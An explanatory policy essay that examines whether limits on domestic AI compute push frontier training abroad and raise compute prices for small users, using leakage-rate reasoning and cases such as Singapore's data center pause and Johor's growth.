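# Do limits on AI compute push training abroad, and who bears the cost?

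## What does the argument against limits on domestic compute say?

Critics of domestic limits on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, argue that these limits make AI more expensive, affecting universities, nonprofits and small businesses first, and send the most advanced training to another country. Governments limit compute in several ways and for different reasons: to protect a local power grid, to slow AI down, or to keep a rival from catching up. Developers measure compute in operations, chip-hours or chips. AI chips are processors built for this work, such as Nvidia's H100 or newer B200, and they sit in data centers.

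In training, a developer builds a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until the output improves. Inference means running the finished model for users, which continues after training ends for as long as the model has customers.

Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the best current capability, do most of that training on a small number of very large clusters. A training run needs a great many chips that constantly exchange results, which is easier when they share a site. Chhabra (2025) described to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, and soon millions. The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest sites and finds that the computing capacity of the top site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Such a site typically costs $29 billion per gigawatt of power, according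 to Epoch AI (2025), and few countries could run several gigawatts of them. Thirty gigawatts would be about 5% of the average load on the American grid and 90% of the load on the British one.

Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. But one big data center can run many jobs for many users, and Epoch AI also points out that much of the world's AI compute is used by others besides frontier developers. A rule that stops a data center from being built therefore blocks those other uses as well as the training of large models.

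### Three kinds of limit

A construction limit stops or slows the building of data centers in a given place. In July 2026, for example, New York State began a pause of up to a year on environmental permits for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts (Brookings, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, 2026).

A use cap limits how much compute a developer may spend on a given activity, such as training. Real examples are hard to find. The nearest American one is a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. That amounts to a cap of zero on the work it covers. A compute threshold differs from a cap because it triggers extra duties, and a developer who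 accepts them may keep training above it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked.

An export control requires a government license to send chips, or services built on them, to certain countries or buyers. In April 2025 the United States banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to satisfy earlier controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* covers this episode.

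Export controls and limits at home can affect prices differently, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other, though people often discuss them as one policy. A construction limit leaves fewer places at home to plug chips in. An export control keeps chips at home that would otherwise have left, so any effect on domestic prices should be downward. Some senators have wanted that. A proposal in the Congressional Record (2025) would have restricted exports of less advanced AI chips to countries of concern for as long as American buyers were still waiting for the same chips.

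### The argument in five premises

Most critics make only part of the case. Put together, it runs like this:

1. A limit on compute at home cuts supply below what companies would otherwise have built.
2. Demand keeps growing, so the price of compute rises.
3. Those who rent at current prices feel the squeeze first.
4. Frontier developers can pay the higher price, or they can leave.
5. Frontier training continues abroad, under weaker rules.

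Diogo Costa, president of the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market institute, makes the clearest case that limits would raise the price of compute. FEE's *The Affordability Crisis Is Coming for AI* (2026) compares data center moratoriums to the zoning rules that made housing scarce. Costa argues that large companies can afford the scarce capacity, while startups, nonprofits, small businesses, universities and researchers "will pay the premium—or go without." Costa expects free AI services to be among the first to disappear, which would hurt people in poorer countries most. The essay gives many figures on electricity, water and county tax revenue, but none on the price of compute.

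Software firms make the same case as buyers of compute. ACT | The App Association (2026), a trade group for app developers, argues that small businesses have the most to lose because cloud services spared them the cost of buying servers. MindStudio, in *The Compute Paradox*, gives the most detailed account of which buyers are hurt. Large companies own their machines or have locked in rates by contract, while small teams pay whatever the market charges that month. A large enterprise can absorb a 15–20% increase, but the same increase can put an end to a product that runs on a few hundred dollars a month. Those percentages are only illustrative, and MindStudio sells a service that it recommends as protection against such increases. It cites as a precedent the chip shortage of 2022 and 2023, when small teams waited months for H100s. Because that shortage came from a surge in demand, it is some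 evidence about who suffers when compute is scarce, but it doesn't show whether a construction limit makes compute scarce.

The relocation half of the argument has more supporters. Jeffrey Depp makes the free-market case that demand for computing persists after a government refuses a data center, so the facility "simply goes elsewhere". His *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) adds that scarcity favors companies large enough to wait, lobby, litigate or move, and that a community that refuses a data center loses its say over the design. The Cato Institute warns that people building cutting-edge AI applications may have to migrate to regions with the infrastructure. Two former senators, the Republican Saxby Chambliss and the Democrat Kent Conrad, wrote in Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026) that a ban "does not stop AI from being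 built." Bennett's *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground* (2026) reports that Sen. John Fetterman warned after the state's pause that "China wins". The part about weaker rules appears in an essay by Bustamante, an energy company executive, who expects the work to go to countries with fewer environmental protections and no democratic accountability.

Not all of these critics oppose regulating AI. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge shares many of the safety worries behind the moratorium proposals but expects the proposals to fail. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Purser calls a moratorium a "double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to constrain compute, and constrains compute to pause capabilities. Purser argues that facilities would go up in friendlier jurisdictions and the United States would lose the leverage of hosting them.

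### Which premises need evidence

The claim that a limit cuts supply is empirical rather than true by definition, because blocking a project that nobody would have built removes no compute. Depp reports that the Texas grid queue held roughly 1,800 proposed projects totaling 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and that many were plainly speculative.

Economic reasoning supports the price premise up to a point. If supply falls and demand doesn't, the price rises. The size of the increase has to be measured, and it depends on how much capacity the rule removes and how easily buyers can rent elsewhere.

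The claim about who suffers first combines a reasonable inference with a question of fact. It is reasonable to expect that buyers of spot compute, who rent at the current price, will feel an increase before buyers of reserved compute, whose price is fixed by contract, often for years. Whether universities and nonprofits are mostly spot buyers is a question of fact. The distinction between spot and reserved compute also matters more here than the one MindStudio emphasizes, between owners and renters. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, have themselves depended almost entirely on the big cloud companies for compute. If they are better protected than a startup, the reason is their contracts and money, not ownership.

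Critics of limits disagree about how frontier developers would respond. MindStudio thinks a moratorium would not meaningfully slow the largest companies, because they have already built or committed to so much capacity. If so, they would have little reason to leave. But MindStudio's claim is probably too strong. The record for the largest site doubles every seven months, so a developer that keeps only what it has now would quickly fall behind. Developers would therefore be under pressure to find new capacity, though not necessarily abroad.

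The last premise is entirely empirical, and it skips a step. Most of the limits that critics attack are local or state rules, and a project that New York turns away would go first to another state. Chambliss and Conrad move in a few lines from bans in more than 300 American communities to China's plan to double its data center capacity. But a county's refusal does not send a training run overseas while another county will accept it. Limits could push training abroad only if they were national, or if there were enough local limits to have the same effect.

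There is a further difficulty, which none of these critics takes up. Call the compute that appears abroad because of a limit, divided by the compute the limit removes at home, the leakage rate. If a national limit cancels 10 gigawatts at home, and 4 gigawatts go up abroad that nobody would otherwise have built there, the leakage rate is 40%. Now suppose it were 100%. World supply would be unchanged, and since people can rent chips over a network, an American startup could go on renting at something close to the old price, plus whatever the foreign sites cost extra. At 0% the scarcity would be at its worst and no training would have moved. So the two halves of the argument trade off against each other. A critic can hold a moderate version of both, but not that a limit leaves the world's AI development entirely unslowed and also makes compute badly scarce for small users. (Some work has to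 stay onshore, for reasons of speed or data law, and for that work the price could rise even with high leakage.)

### What supporters of limits answer

Supporters of a moratorium agree that it would slow AI, because that is their aim. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the federal bill would slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up." Supporters respond to the concern that training would move abroad by saying that the United States can restrict exports as well. The same bill would ban shipments of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards. The later superintelligence bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements.

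Purser objects that those safeguards include domestic priorities unrelated to AI safety, such as union labor, which other countries have no reason to copy. Purser also argues that long-lasting export controls push countries like China to build their own chips. These objections have force against this list of conditions but less against the general idea of pairing a domestic limit with export controls, and Purser favors aggressive chip controls. The supporters have said much less about the price half of the argument. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has a condition to protect consumers' electricity bills but no provision on what a university or a small firm would pay for compute.

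### Machines, companies and legal authority

"Training moves abroad" can mean that the machines move, that the company moves, or that the work moves beyond the reach of the government that set the limit. These often happen separately. Even within one country, a developer can use machines that another firm owns, as Anthropic does with SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center, according to Epoch AI. An American developer could likewise rent a cluster overseas without moving any employees. Here, offshoring means moving training to machines in another country, whether or not the company moves too.

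Whether a developer can escape a compute limit by moving its machines abroad depends on what the limit applies to. A construction limit applies to land, so it doesn't cover a data center across the border. A use cap can apply to the developer, wherever its machines are. Under a headquarters test, for example, the rule applies according to where a company or its ultimate parent is based, so escaping it would mean moving or selling the company. Legal authority can also follow the hardware. The moratorium bill's export section covers reexport from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, so American law would still apply to a chip that left the United States years ago. Remote access, which means renting chips over a network without owning or importing them, needs its own rules, and the United States turned to it in November 2026.

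Rules about companies still leave gaps. *The United States Federal Government Should Enact a Moratorium*, a guide for competitive debaters, points out that Washington might forbid American companies to build data centers abroad but could not forbid foreign companies to build them and lease them to American ones. Washington could, however, forbid American companies to sign those leases, which would also be a rule about companies.

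The phrase "weaker rules" conflates two sets of rules. An overseas data center is subject to the host country's laws on water, emissions and land, which may well be laxer. But the American developer renting it is still an American company, and if Congress wrote rules for how such companies train and test their models, those rules could apply to the developer wherever the chips are.

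## What makes AI training easy or hard to move abroad?

The engineers who train a model rarely work near the machines, and instead send their code over a network to a cluster somewhere else. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so working remotely on someone else's machines is already normal for them.

Training chips work best together on one site, but that site can be almost anywhere because no user is waiting for a response. Even when a user is waiting, distance adds very little delay. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York and four times as long to reach Tokyo, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. A few live services, such as self-driving cars and AI-driven video games, may still need machines close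 to their users.

A trained model is also easy to bring home. Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that make up the model. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could carry across an ocean in under half an hour. The developer could then run the model for American customers from American data centers.

### What ties training down

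A developer moving training abroad needs chips as well as a site. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build (CNAS 2026). Demand still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The shortage holds back newcomers more than established developers, because a company that has already ordered chips for a site at home can redirect them abroad, if it can get any export license it needs.

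Electricity supply limits how much of the AI industry could move abroad. Epoch AI expected AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 2.5% of China's power generation, but 25% of Japan's and 50% of France's. The largest single site then planned, at 3.3 gigawatts, would take 5% of the French total. So one developer could find enough power abroad far more easily than the whole American industry could. But delivering several gigawatts to one small region is hard even in a country with plenty of electricity.

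GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), drawing on Epoch AI's data, reports that construction takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years from groundbreaking to operation. The very largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The fastest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, was on course to reach a gigawatt in 12 months when Quartz (2026) reported on it. These figures probably understate how long it would take to build abroad. For its gigawatt-scale sites, Epoch AI counts from the start of land clearing or construction, which leaves out much of the time spent finding land, negotiating for power and getting permits. Those sites are also all in the United States, and a company building in a country for the first time would probably need longer.

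Money is a looser constraint. When Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion in August 2026, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Still, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs $32 billion for construction and equipment, and a developer that abandons a half-built site loses much of what it has spent there. Companies also have less spare cash than they did. Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders will ask companies that have to borrow whether a foreign government, or Washington, could cut off a site abroad.

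The cost of security risks is harder to estimate. Weights are easy to copy home, which also makes them easy to steal. Epoch AI points out that thousands of workers from many organizations build a gigawatt-scale site, and that its cooling equipment is visible from space. These risks exist at home too, but abroad the developer also depends on the host country's police and intelligence services, who might want the weights for themselves.

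Finally, the country that exports the chips can attach conditions to them. The United States went furthest with the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes. It required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide, exempted 18 countries and capped what most others could buy. It also required the big American cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Such a rule would have prevented an American cloud company facing a construction limit at home from moving most of its machines abroad, even to a friendly country. American controls can now cover finished models too. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* recounts how the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026.

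### Where the machines are now

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for everywhere else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's share at about 5%. Because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, the forecast gives China about 11.5% of the world total in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power in units of one H100 chip.

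These shares are easy to confuse with figures about nationality. American Action Forum writes that American firms accounted for 96% of compute capacity at the end of 2025, but it counts chips by the company that designed them, with Nvidia at 67%, Google at 18% and Amazon at 11%. An Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data center therefore counts as American. The 71% share held by five American companies counts chips by owner, and its closeness to the 72% located in the United States is a coincidence. A Microsoft cluster in Europe counts toward the 71% but not the 72%.

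In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) draw the same distinction across the whole AI industry. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine of the supply chain positions they track, but only one is located on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. They argue that neither kind of connection is enough by itself to give a government control. For compute, the designer's nationality matters mainly for export controls.

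The largest sites are mostly American as well. In Epoch AI's ranking by power capacity, the top four are in Indiana, Tennessee, Texas and Georgia. The largest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has a capacity of 1,037 megawatts. The fifth is in Johor, Malaysia, and has a little under half that capacity, at 473 megawatts. So it is possible to build at close to frontier scale outside the United States and China, though the five sites with the most computing power are all American.

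### When a developer moves

A developer will move training abroad when the limit costs it more than moving would, counting the delay as a cost. In symbols, it moves if

L > M + D

where L is what the developer loses by staying under the limit, M is the extra expense of operating abroad (rent, power, security, legal work) and D is the value of the time lost before the foreign machines are running. L depends on the developer's best remaining option at home. If a neighboring state will take the project, or another tenant will give up its chips for a price, L may be small.

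Delay sets a developer back whether it waits at home or waits for a data center to be built abroad. The record for compute at a single site is doubling every seven months, so a developer that holds the record and adds nothing for two years ends up with less than a tenth of the new one.

Whether a limit pushes training abroad depends partly on how long it lasts compared with the time needed to get a cluster running elsewhere. If a national pause would delay a new cluster by two years and a foreign site takes three years to build, the developer gains nothing by going, even if the host country offers free land and power. If it can instead rent a foreign cluster within three months, it gains 21 months and will go if those months are worth more than the extra rent and risk. A pause of up to a year, like New York's, would expire before a typical foreign site begun the same day was running. Companies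 that expect the government to renew the pause would plan for a longer delay.

Renting can take weeks or months rather than years because the building, the power and the chips are already in place. Chinese customers have rented chips outside China, which American rules generally permitted as of April 2026, according to Epoch AI. But supply is limited. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found public cloud regions in 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip. China and the United States had 49 of these GPU regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The same researchers found that some countries' chips suit only inference, so developers can rent for training in even fewer places.

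The bigger obstacle is the size of the largest training runs. The developer xAI trained its model Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and Epoch AI calculated that, on the trend at the time, the largest run two years later would need about 2.5 million. Colossus 2, the most powerful site today, has the equivalent of 1.1 million. Very few companies that rent out compute could offer a cluster large enough for a frontier run. A developer could split the run across several smaller sites and use spare power wherever it found some, but more connections mean more points of failure. Epoch AI's best guess was that single-site training would remain the norm for those two years. For now, renting abroad looks more practical for experiments and mid-sized runs than for frontier runs.

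A developer that wants to rent a cluster abroad usually has to outbid an existing tenant. This is possible because plenty of AI compute still goes to users other than the top developers, though Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years. Outbidding a tenant doesn't add to the world's compute. If an American developer takes over a cluster in Osaka from a Japanese company, the Japanese company has to find chips elsewhere. Training has moved abroad, but the leakage rate is zero because the cluster already existed.

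### Working out the leakage rate

At a leakage rate of 30%, a limit that removes 100 units of compute at home adds 30 abroad, and the world total falls by 70. More generally, if a limit removes R units at home and the leakage rate is λ, the world total falls by R × (1 − λ).

For the rate to exceed 100%, developers would have to build more abroad than they gave up at home. If they gave up 100 units at home and built 120 abroad, the world total would rise by 20. This could happen if the limit pushed developers to a country where they could get power sooner, or where the government paid part of the bill, and they expanded beyond their original plans. But the 20 extra units need chips, which aren't available while factories are running near full output, so a rate above 100% is implausible until manufacturers can make more.

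Europe 2031 makes a similar argument about European subsidies. It expects a European building program to change regional shares but leave the world total about the same, because the supply chain already produces close to its maximum wherever the chips go. If Europe's share tripled to 15% by 2031, the gain would come mostly from the American share, which would fall by about nine percentage points.

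This reasoning implies that a domestic limit would cause high leakage, because chips that can't go into American buildings will be sold to buyers with buildings elsewhere. Those buyers need buildings with power already connected, however. After a large and sudden limit, foreign buildings would be the bottleneck for a year or more, and some chips would sit in storage. Once new sites opened, chips would be the bottleneck again. Leakage would therefore probably start low and rise, so a government that wanted to slow AI worldwide would overestimate the limit's effect if it relied on an estimate from the first year.

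To measure the leakage rate, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the limit, which is difficult when capacity is growing almost everywhere. A Malaysian data center that opens after an American pause counts as leakage only if the pause caused it.

### What carbon leakage suggests

Climate economists have studied the same ratio, which they call the leakage rate, for years. When one country makes it expensive to emit carbon, some production may move to countries where emitting is cheaper, which raises emissions there. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) compared 25 modeling studies and found leakage rates from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of about 27%. A negative rate means that emissions fell abroad too, for instance because cleaner technology spread. An earlier review by Branger and Quirion, also of 25 studies, gave a typical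 range of 5% to 25% and a mean of 14%.

Most estimates from observed trade are at the low end. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and reports a median leakage rate of about 3% and an average of 14%. Another, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, estimates that leakage offset around 13% of the domestic emissions cuts by cement and steel plants. But both papers measure leakage through trade in goods, and building a data center abroad is closer to relocating investment. Chen and colleagues report that studies of actual outcomes found investment shifting in response to carbon trading in the European Union and in China's pilot schemes.

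Denmark may be the most useful precedent. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimates that about 70% of the emissions cuts from a Danish carbon tax would leak, and attributes this to EU climate policies. The EU caps emissions from many industries across the bloc, so firms in other member states can use permits that Danish firms no longer need. Scarce AI chips would work in much the same way, because factories limit the total supply and any chips one buyer gives up can go to another. While chips remain the bottleneck, 70% is probably a better guide to leakage than 14%.

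Compute differs from carbon in other ways that should raise leakage. Steel and cement are heavy and cost money to ship home, while model weights cost almost nothing to send. A firm facing a carbon price can pay it and stay, but a firm facing a construction ban has to wait or go elsewhere. Governments can also charge importers for the carbon in foreign steel. In the regression by Chen and colleagues, border charges and similar measures lower the leakage rate by about nine percentage points. A border charge would be hard to collect on a file, although a government could restrict domestic sales of models trained in ways it had forbidden.

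Other differences should lower leakage, at least for a limit covering the whole United States. Carbon leakage falls by about 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10% of global emissions covered. One study that Chen and colleagues cite found that leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. The world's 38 emissions trading systems together cover only about 23% of emissions, while a single American law could apply in the country where 72% of AI compute is located. A limit in one state or one small country would not have this advantage.

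The United States can also refuse export licenses for chips that its own limit on data center construction has left with nowhere to be installed. Climate regulators lack this power. European officials, for example, can't stop a foreign steelmaker from buying a furnace. If Washington refused licenses consistently, and smugglers didn't get around it, leakage would fall toward zero and the world's supply of AI compute would shrink by nearly the full amount of the US cut. Chinese manufacturers could replace little of it soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

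## Where does data center capacity go when a place stops building?

Singapore has one of the longest records of what happens after a place stops building data centers. In 2019 its government paused the release of state land for them and stopped new ones on state land already in use. Approved capacity on industrial state land had risen from 307 megawatts in one five-year period to 768 megawatts in the next, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's answer to a parliamentary question, *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021).

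Singapore's government lifted the pause in 2022 but has rationed new capacity since. The country had about 1,000 megawatts by then, and the ministry announced in its *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) that officials would be more selective about new projects. They awarded 80 megawatts in 2023 and another 200 in August 2026, when more than 16 other proposals were unsuccessful (Koh, *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*, 2026).

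Meanwhile, data center capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, grew from almost nothing to about Singapore's level. Johor had 10 megawatts at the start of 2021, according to W.Media's *Johor*. The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield counted 94 megawatts in operation in 2023 and 1,110 in the first half of 2026, according to *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026). EdgeProp reported 1,118 megawatts for Singapore at that point, though the law firm Pinsent Masons puts it nearer 1,400.

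Some figures for Johor are much larger, usually because they include sites that don't exist yet. The research firm DC Byte (2024) put the state's total above 1,500 megawatts in February 2024, when only a small fraction of that was running.

Four years after Singapore's pause began, Johor had under 100 megawatts of data center capacity in operation. More than nine-tenths of its present capacity opened after Singapore had officially lifted the pause. This fits the expectation that leakage starts low and rises as new data centers open abroad.

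### How much of Johor's boom did the pause cause?

Calculating a leakage rate for Singapore requires guessing how much capacity it would have built without the pause. At the earlier pace of 768 megawatts every five years, the government would have approved about 1,075 megawatts in the seven years to mid-2026. It allocated 280 megawatts in its two rounds, which leaves a gap of about 800. But the pace of approvals had already risen by a factor of two and a half. If it had risen by that factor once more and then held steady, the gap would be about 2,400 megawatts.

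Johor added 1,100 megawatts, about 140% of the smaller gap and 45% of the larger one. Both percentages include everything Johor built, whether or not the pause caused it, so they overstate leakage to Johor. They also leave out the Indonesian island of Batam, which DC Byte lists as another spillover market. The range is too wide to give a usable leakage rate, but it suggests that if Singapore would have kept to its old pace without the pause, some of Johor's growth must have had other causes.

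AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by a research office that monitors East Asian economies, lists Singapore's pause on new data centers as one of many causes of the boom. Malaysia also had spare generating capacity, plenty of water and the lowest average electricity price of the five Southeast Asian economies compared. It offered tax breaks, and both American and Chinese companies saw it as neutral ground.

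The rest of Malaysia had those advantages too, so the Klang Valley around Kuala Lumpur is a useful comparison. It is the country's older data center hub, but in 2024 it had only 107 megawatts across 37 sites, while Johor had 397 megawatts across 12. Johor is close to Singapore's undersea cables and to its engineers, whom operators sometimes need at short notice. But hardly anyone built in Johor before 2019, when it was just as close. The pause probably affected where in the region companies built more than how much they built.

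The kind of work that moved is harder to establish. The pause came before the boom in large AI models, so the projects it first displaced were mostly ordinary cloud computing. As late as the first half of 2025, social media platforms accounted for 61% of the 260 megawatts leased in Johor, according to Malay Mail (2025). A social media company can use a data center to store videos or to train models, so that figure doesn't show what the capacity was used for. Johor now has one of the world's largest AI sites, but some of its AI projects depend on Chinese customers, whose demand Singapore's land policy can't explain. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that a new American chip rule puts those projects at risk.

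Johor has since begun to set limits of its own. AMRO reports that officials rejected about 30% of data center applications between June and October 2024, mostly because operators hadn't shown they would use resources sustainably. The state now blocks less efficient designs and limits water use more tightly than the national guideline, Gupta (2026) reports in *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*. Malaysia's first protests against a data center took place in Johor, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Cushman & Wakefield finds that Thailand and Indonesia are absorbing overflow from the established hubs, so some capacity may be moving a second time.

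### Dublin and the Netherlands

In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid companies to consider a data center's location and ability to generate its own power before connecting it. The national grid operator, EirGrid, then nearly stopped accepting new data centers in the Dublin area.

Data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Companies that already had grid contracts kept filling their sites. A limit on new connections can therefore take years to reduce growth, and anyone who looks for leakage before then may be looking before there has been any cut to cause it.

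Some developers tried to get around the restriction without leaving by applying for gas connections to generate their own electricity. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a similar policy for the whole country. New data centers must provide generation or storage to match their demand, on site or nearby, and must eventually cover 80% of their annual use with Irish renewable power.

No neighboring region took Dublin's overflow as visibly as Johor took Singapore's. Data center markets such as Madrid and Milan grew in the same years, but demand was rising across Europe, so their growth is weak evidence that Dublin's limits pushed data centers there. Most of the business at stake was cloud computing for European customers, which there were reasons to keep in Europe that wouldn't apply to a training run.

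The Dutch restrictions began in July 2019, when Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped new data centers for a year. Both then allowed them again, with limits on growth. In February 2022 the national government temporarily barred most hyperscale data centers, which it defined as sites of more than 10 hectares using at least 70 megawatts. A dispute over Meta's planned site in the town of Zeewolde had made data centers a national issue, and Meta dropped the project later that year.

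Since 2024 the national rules have confined new hyperscale sites to two areas in the north, around Eemshaven and Middenmeer. Middenmeer is about 50 kilometers from Amsterdam, and Eemshaven is on the coast in the far northeast. The policy therefore steers large projects within the country. Google and Microsoft had already built there before the rules took effect, so not all later growth in these areas should be counted as displaced from elsewhere.

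### American limits in 2026

Gov. Kathy Hochul ordered New York's yearlong permit pause in July 2026. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that the state plans to spend the year studying how data centers affect energy demand, and to make them pay more for power or supply their own. New York isn't one of the main hubs. It had 134 data centers in February 2026, compared with 570 in Virginia and 407 in Texas (Scott, *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, 2026). A developer that New York turned away would have had plenty of other options among the states.

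Texas, one of the biggest of those states, soon adopted a limit too. In early August, Gov. Greg Abbott issued a moratorium that Moran (2026) calls "sprawling" in *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt*. The headline's "thousands of projects" probably overstates how much compute is at stake, since many of the projects in the state's grid queue were speculative. Still, Texas has one of the four largest AI sites in the world, so a long freeze there is more likely to affect frontier training than New York's pause is.

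Maine nearly acted first. Its legislature passed a halt on projects of at least 20 megawatts until late 2027, but Gov. Janet Mills vetoed it in April. Mills supported a pause in principle and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project in Jay, according to *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* (Urwin, 2026). Maine had only eight data centers, so a bill introduced in Virginia, the state with the most, would have had far more effect. It would have stopped applications for new sites until July 2028.

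Counts of local bans vary widely. Brookings reported 100 or more localities with moratoriums in late July, and a tracker that Korolov cites listed 127 jurisdictions besides New York State. The Information analyzed thousands of legal documents and local news reports and found more than 500 active bans at the start of August, including over 150 passed in July. Its count is probably the most complete.

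The number of bans is a poor measure of lost compute. A ban in a rural county that no developer has approached counts the same as one that blocks a gigawatt campus. The rules also differ in what they restrict and for how long. Santa Fe County in New Mexico lowered its power limit from 100 megawatts to one, according to Iceotope's *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)* (2026), while Minneapolis paused only facilities above 350,000 square feet, for six months. The United States has more than 3,000 counties and many thousands of towns, so 500 bans leave most places open, although far fewer have a large power supply available.

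On November 3, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, by a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). These votes are too recent to have had any measurable effect on where companies build.

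### What happened to the blocked projects?

The research group Data Center Watch found that opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. That was roughly as many as in all of 2025, Korolov reports. At the typical cost Epoch AI gives, $29 billion per gigawatt, $130 billion would pay for about 4.5 gigawatts, but only if the developers' announced figures include the chips. If they cover just land and buildings, the blocked or delayed capacity is much larger.

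Delayed and canceled projects have very different implications for leakage, because a delayed project may still be built on the same land a year later, in which case no capacity has moved. Iceotope, which sells data center cooling equipment, writes that more than 75 projects "have been killed" in 2026, but this appears to be Data Center Watch's number with delays counted as cancellations.

Iceotope also argues that the money relocates rather than disappearing, citing a forecast by the credit rating agency Moody's that six large companies would spend $785 billion on capital projects in 2026. The forecast suggests that local bans haven't stopped the industry from expanding, but it doesn't show where any particular project went. Iceotope gives the example of a developer that withdrew a planned 250-megawatt campus in Apex, North Carolina, after the town adopted a one-year moratorium, but it doesn't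 trace where that capacity ended up.

The best available evidence on where capacity goes comes from people in the business. James Mercer, who advises data center companies, told Fortune that the backlash was pushing the big cloud companies "toward wherever power shows up first" more than out of the country (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *While Americans turn against data centers, Brazil offers tax breaks*). Morgan Stanley also saw that sites were getting harder to secure, telling clients in August that "capital alone no longer clears a site" (Fortune, 2026). Mercer's view is plausible because building at another American site avoids a foreign legal system and export licenses. But it is one adviser's judgment, and tracking a series of projects would provide much better evidence.

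### Has capacity moved to Latin America?

Commentators mention Latin America most often as the destination. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, argues that technology companies may look there for less resistance as American voters turn against them. Carlos Barrera runs Atlas Renewable Energy, a power company that operates in the region and stands to gain if data centers move there. He called the region "an attractive release valve" for limits on American capacity.

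The reporting so far suggests that the American backlash is not the main cause of the region's data center growth. Osmonbekov attributes much of that growth to local customers, not to American companies relocating. Brazil is OpenAI's third-largest market by weekly users. Several of the best-known investments also began before the backlash. Amazon has been building data centers in Brazil since 2011, and Microsoft announced its $2.7 billion commitment there in 2024.

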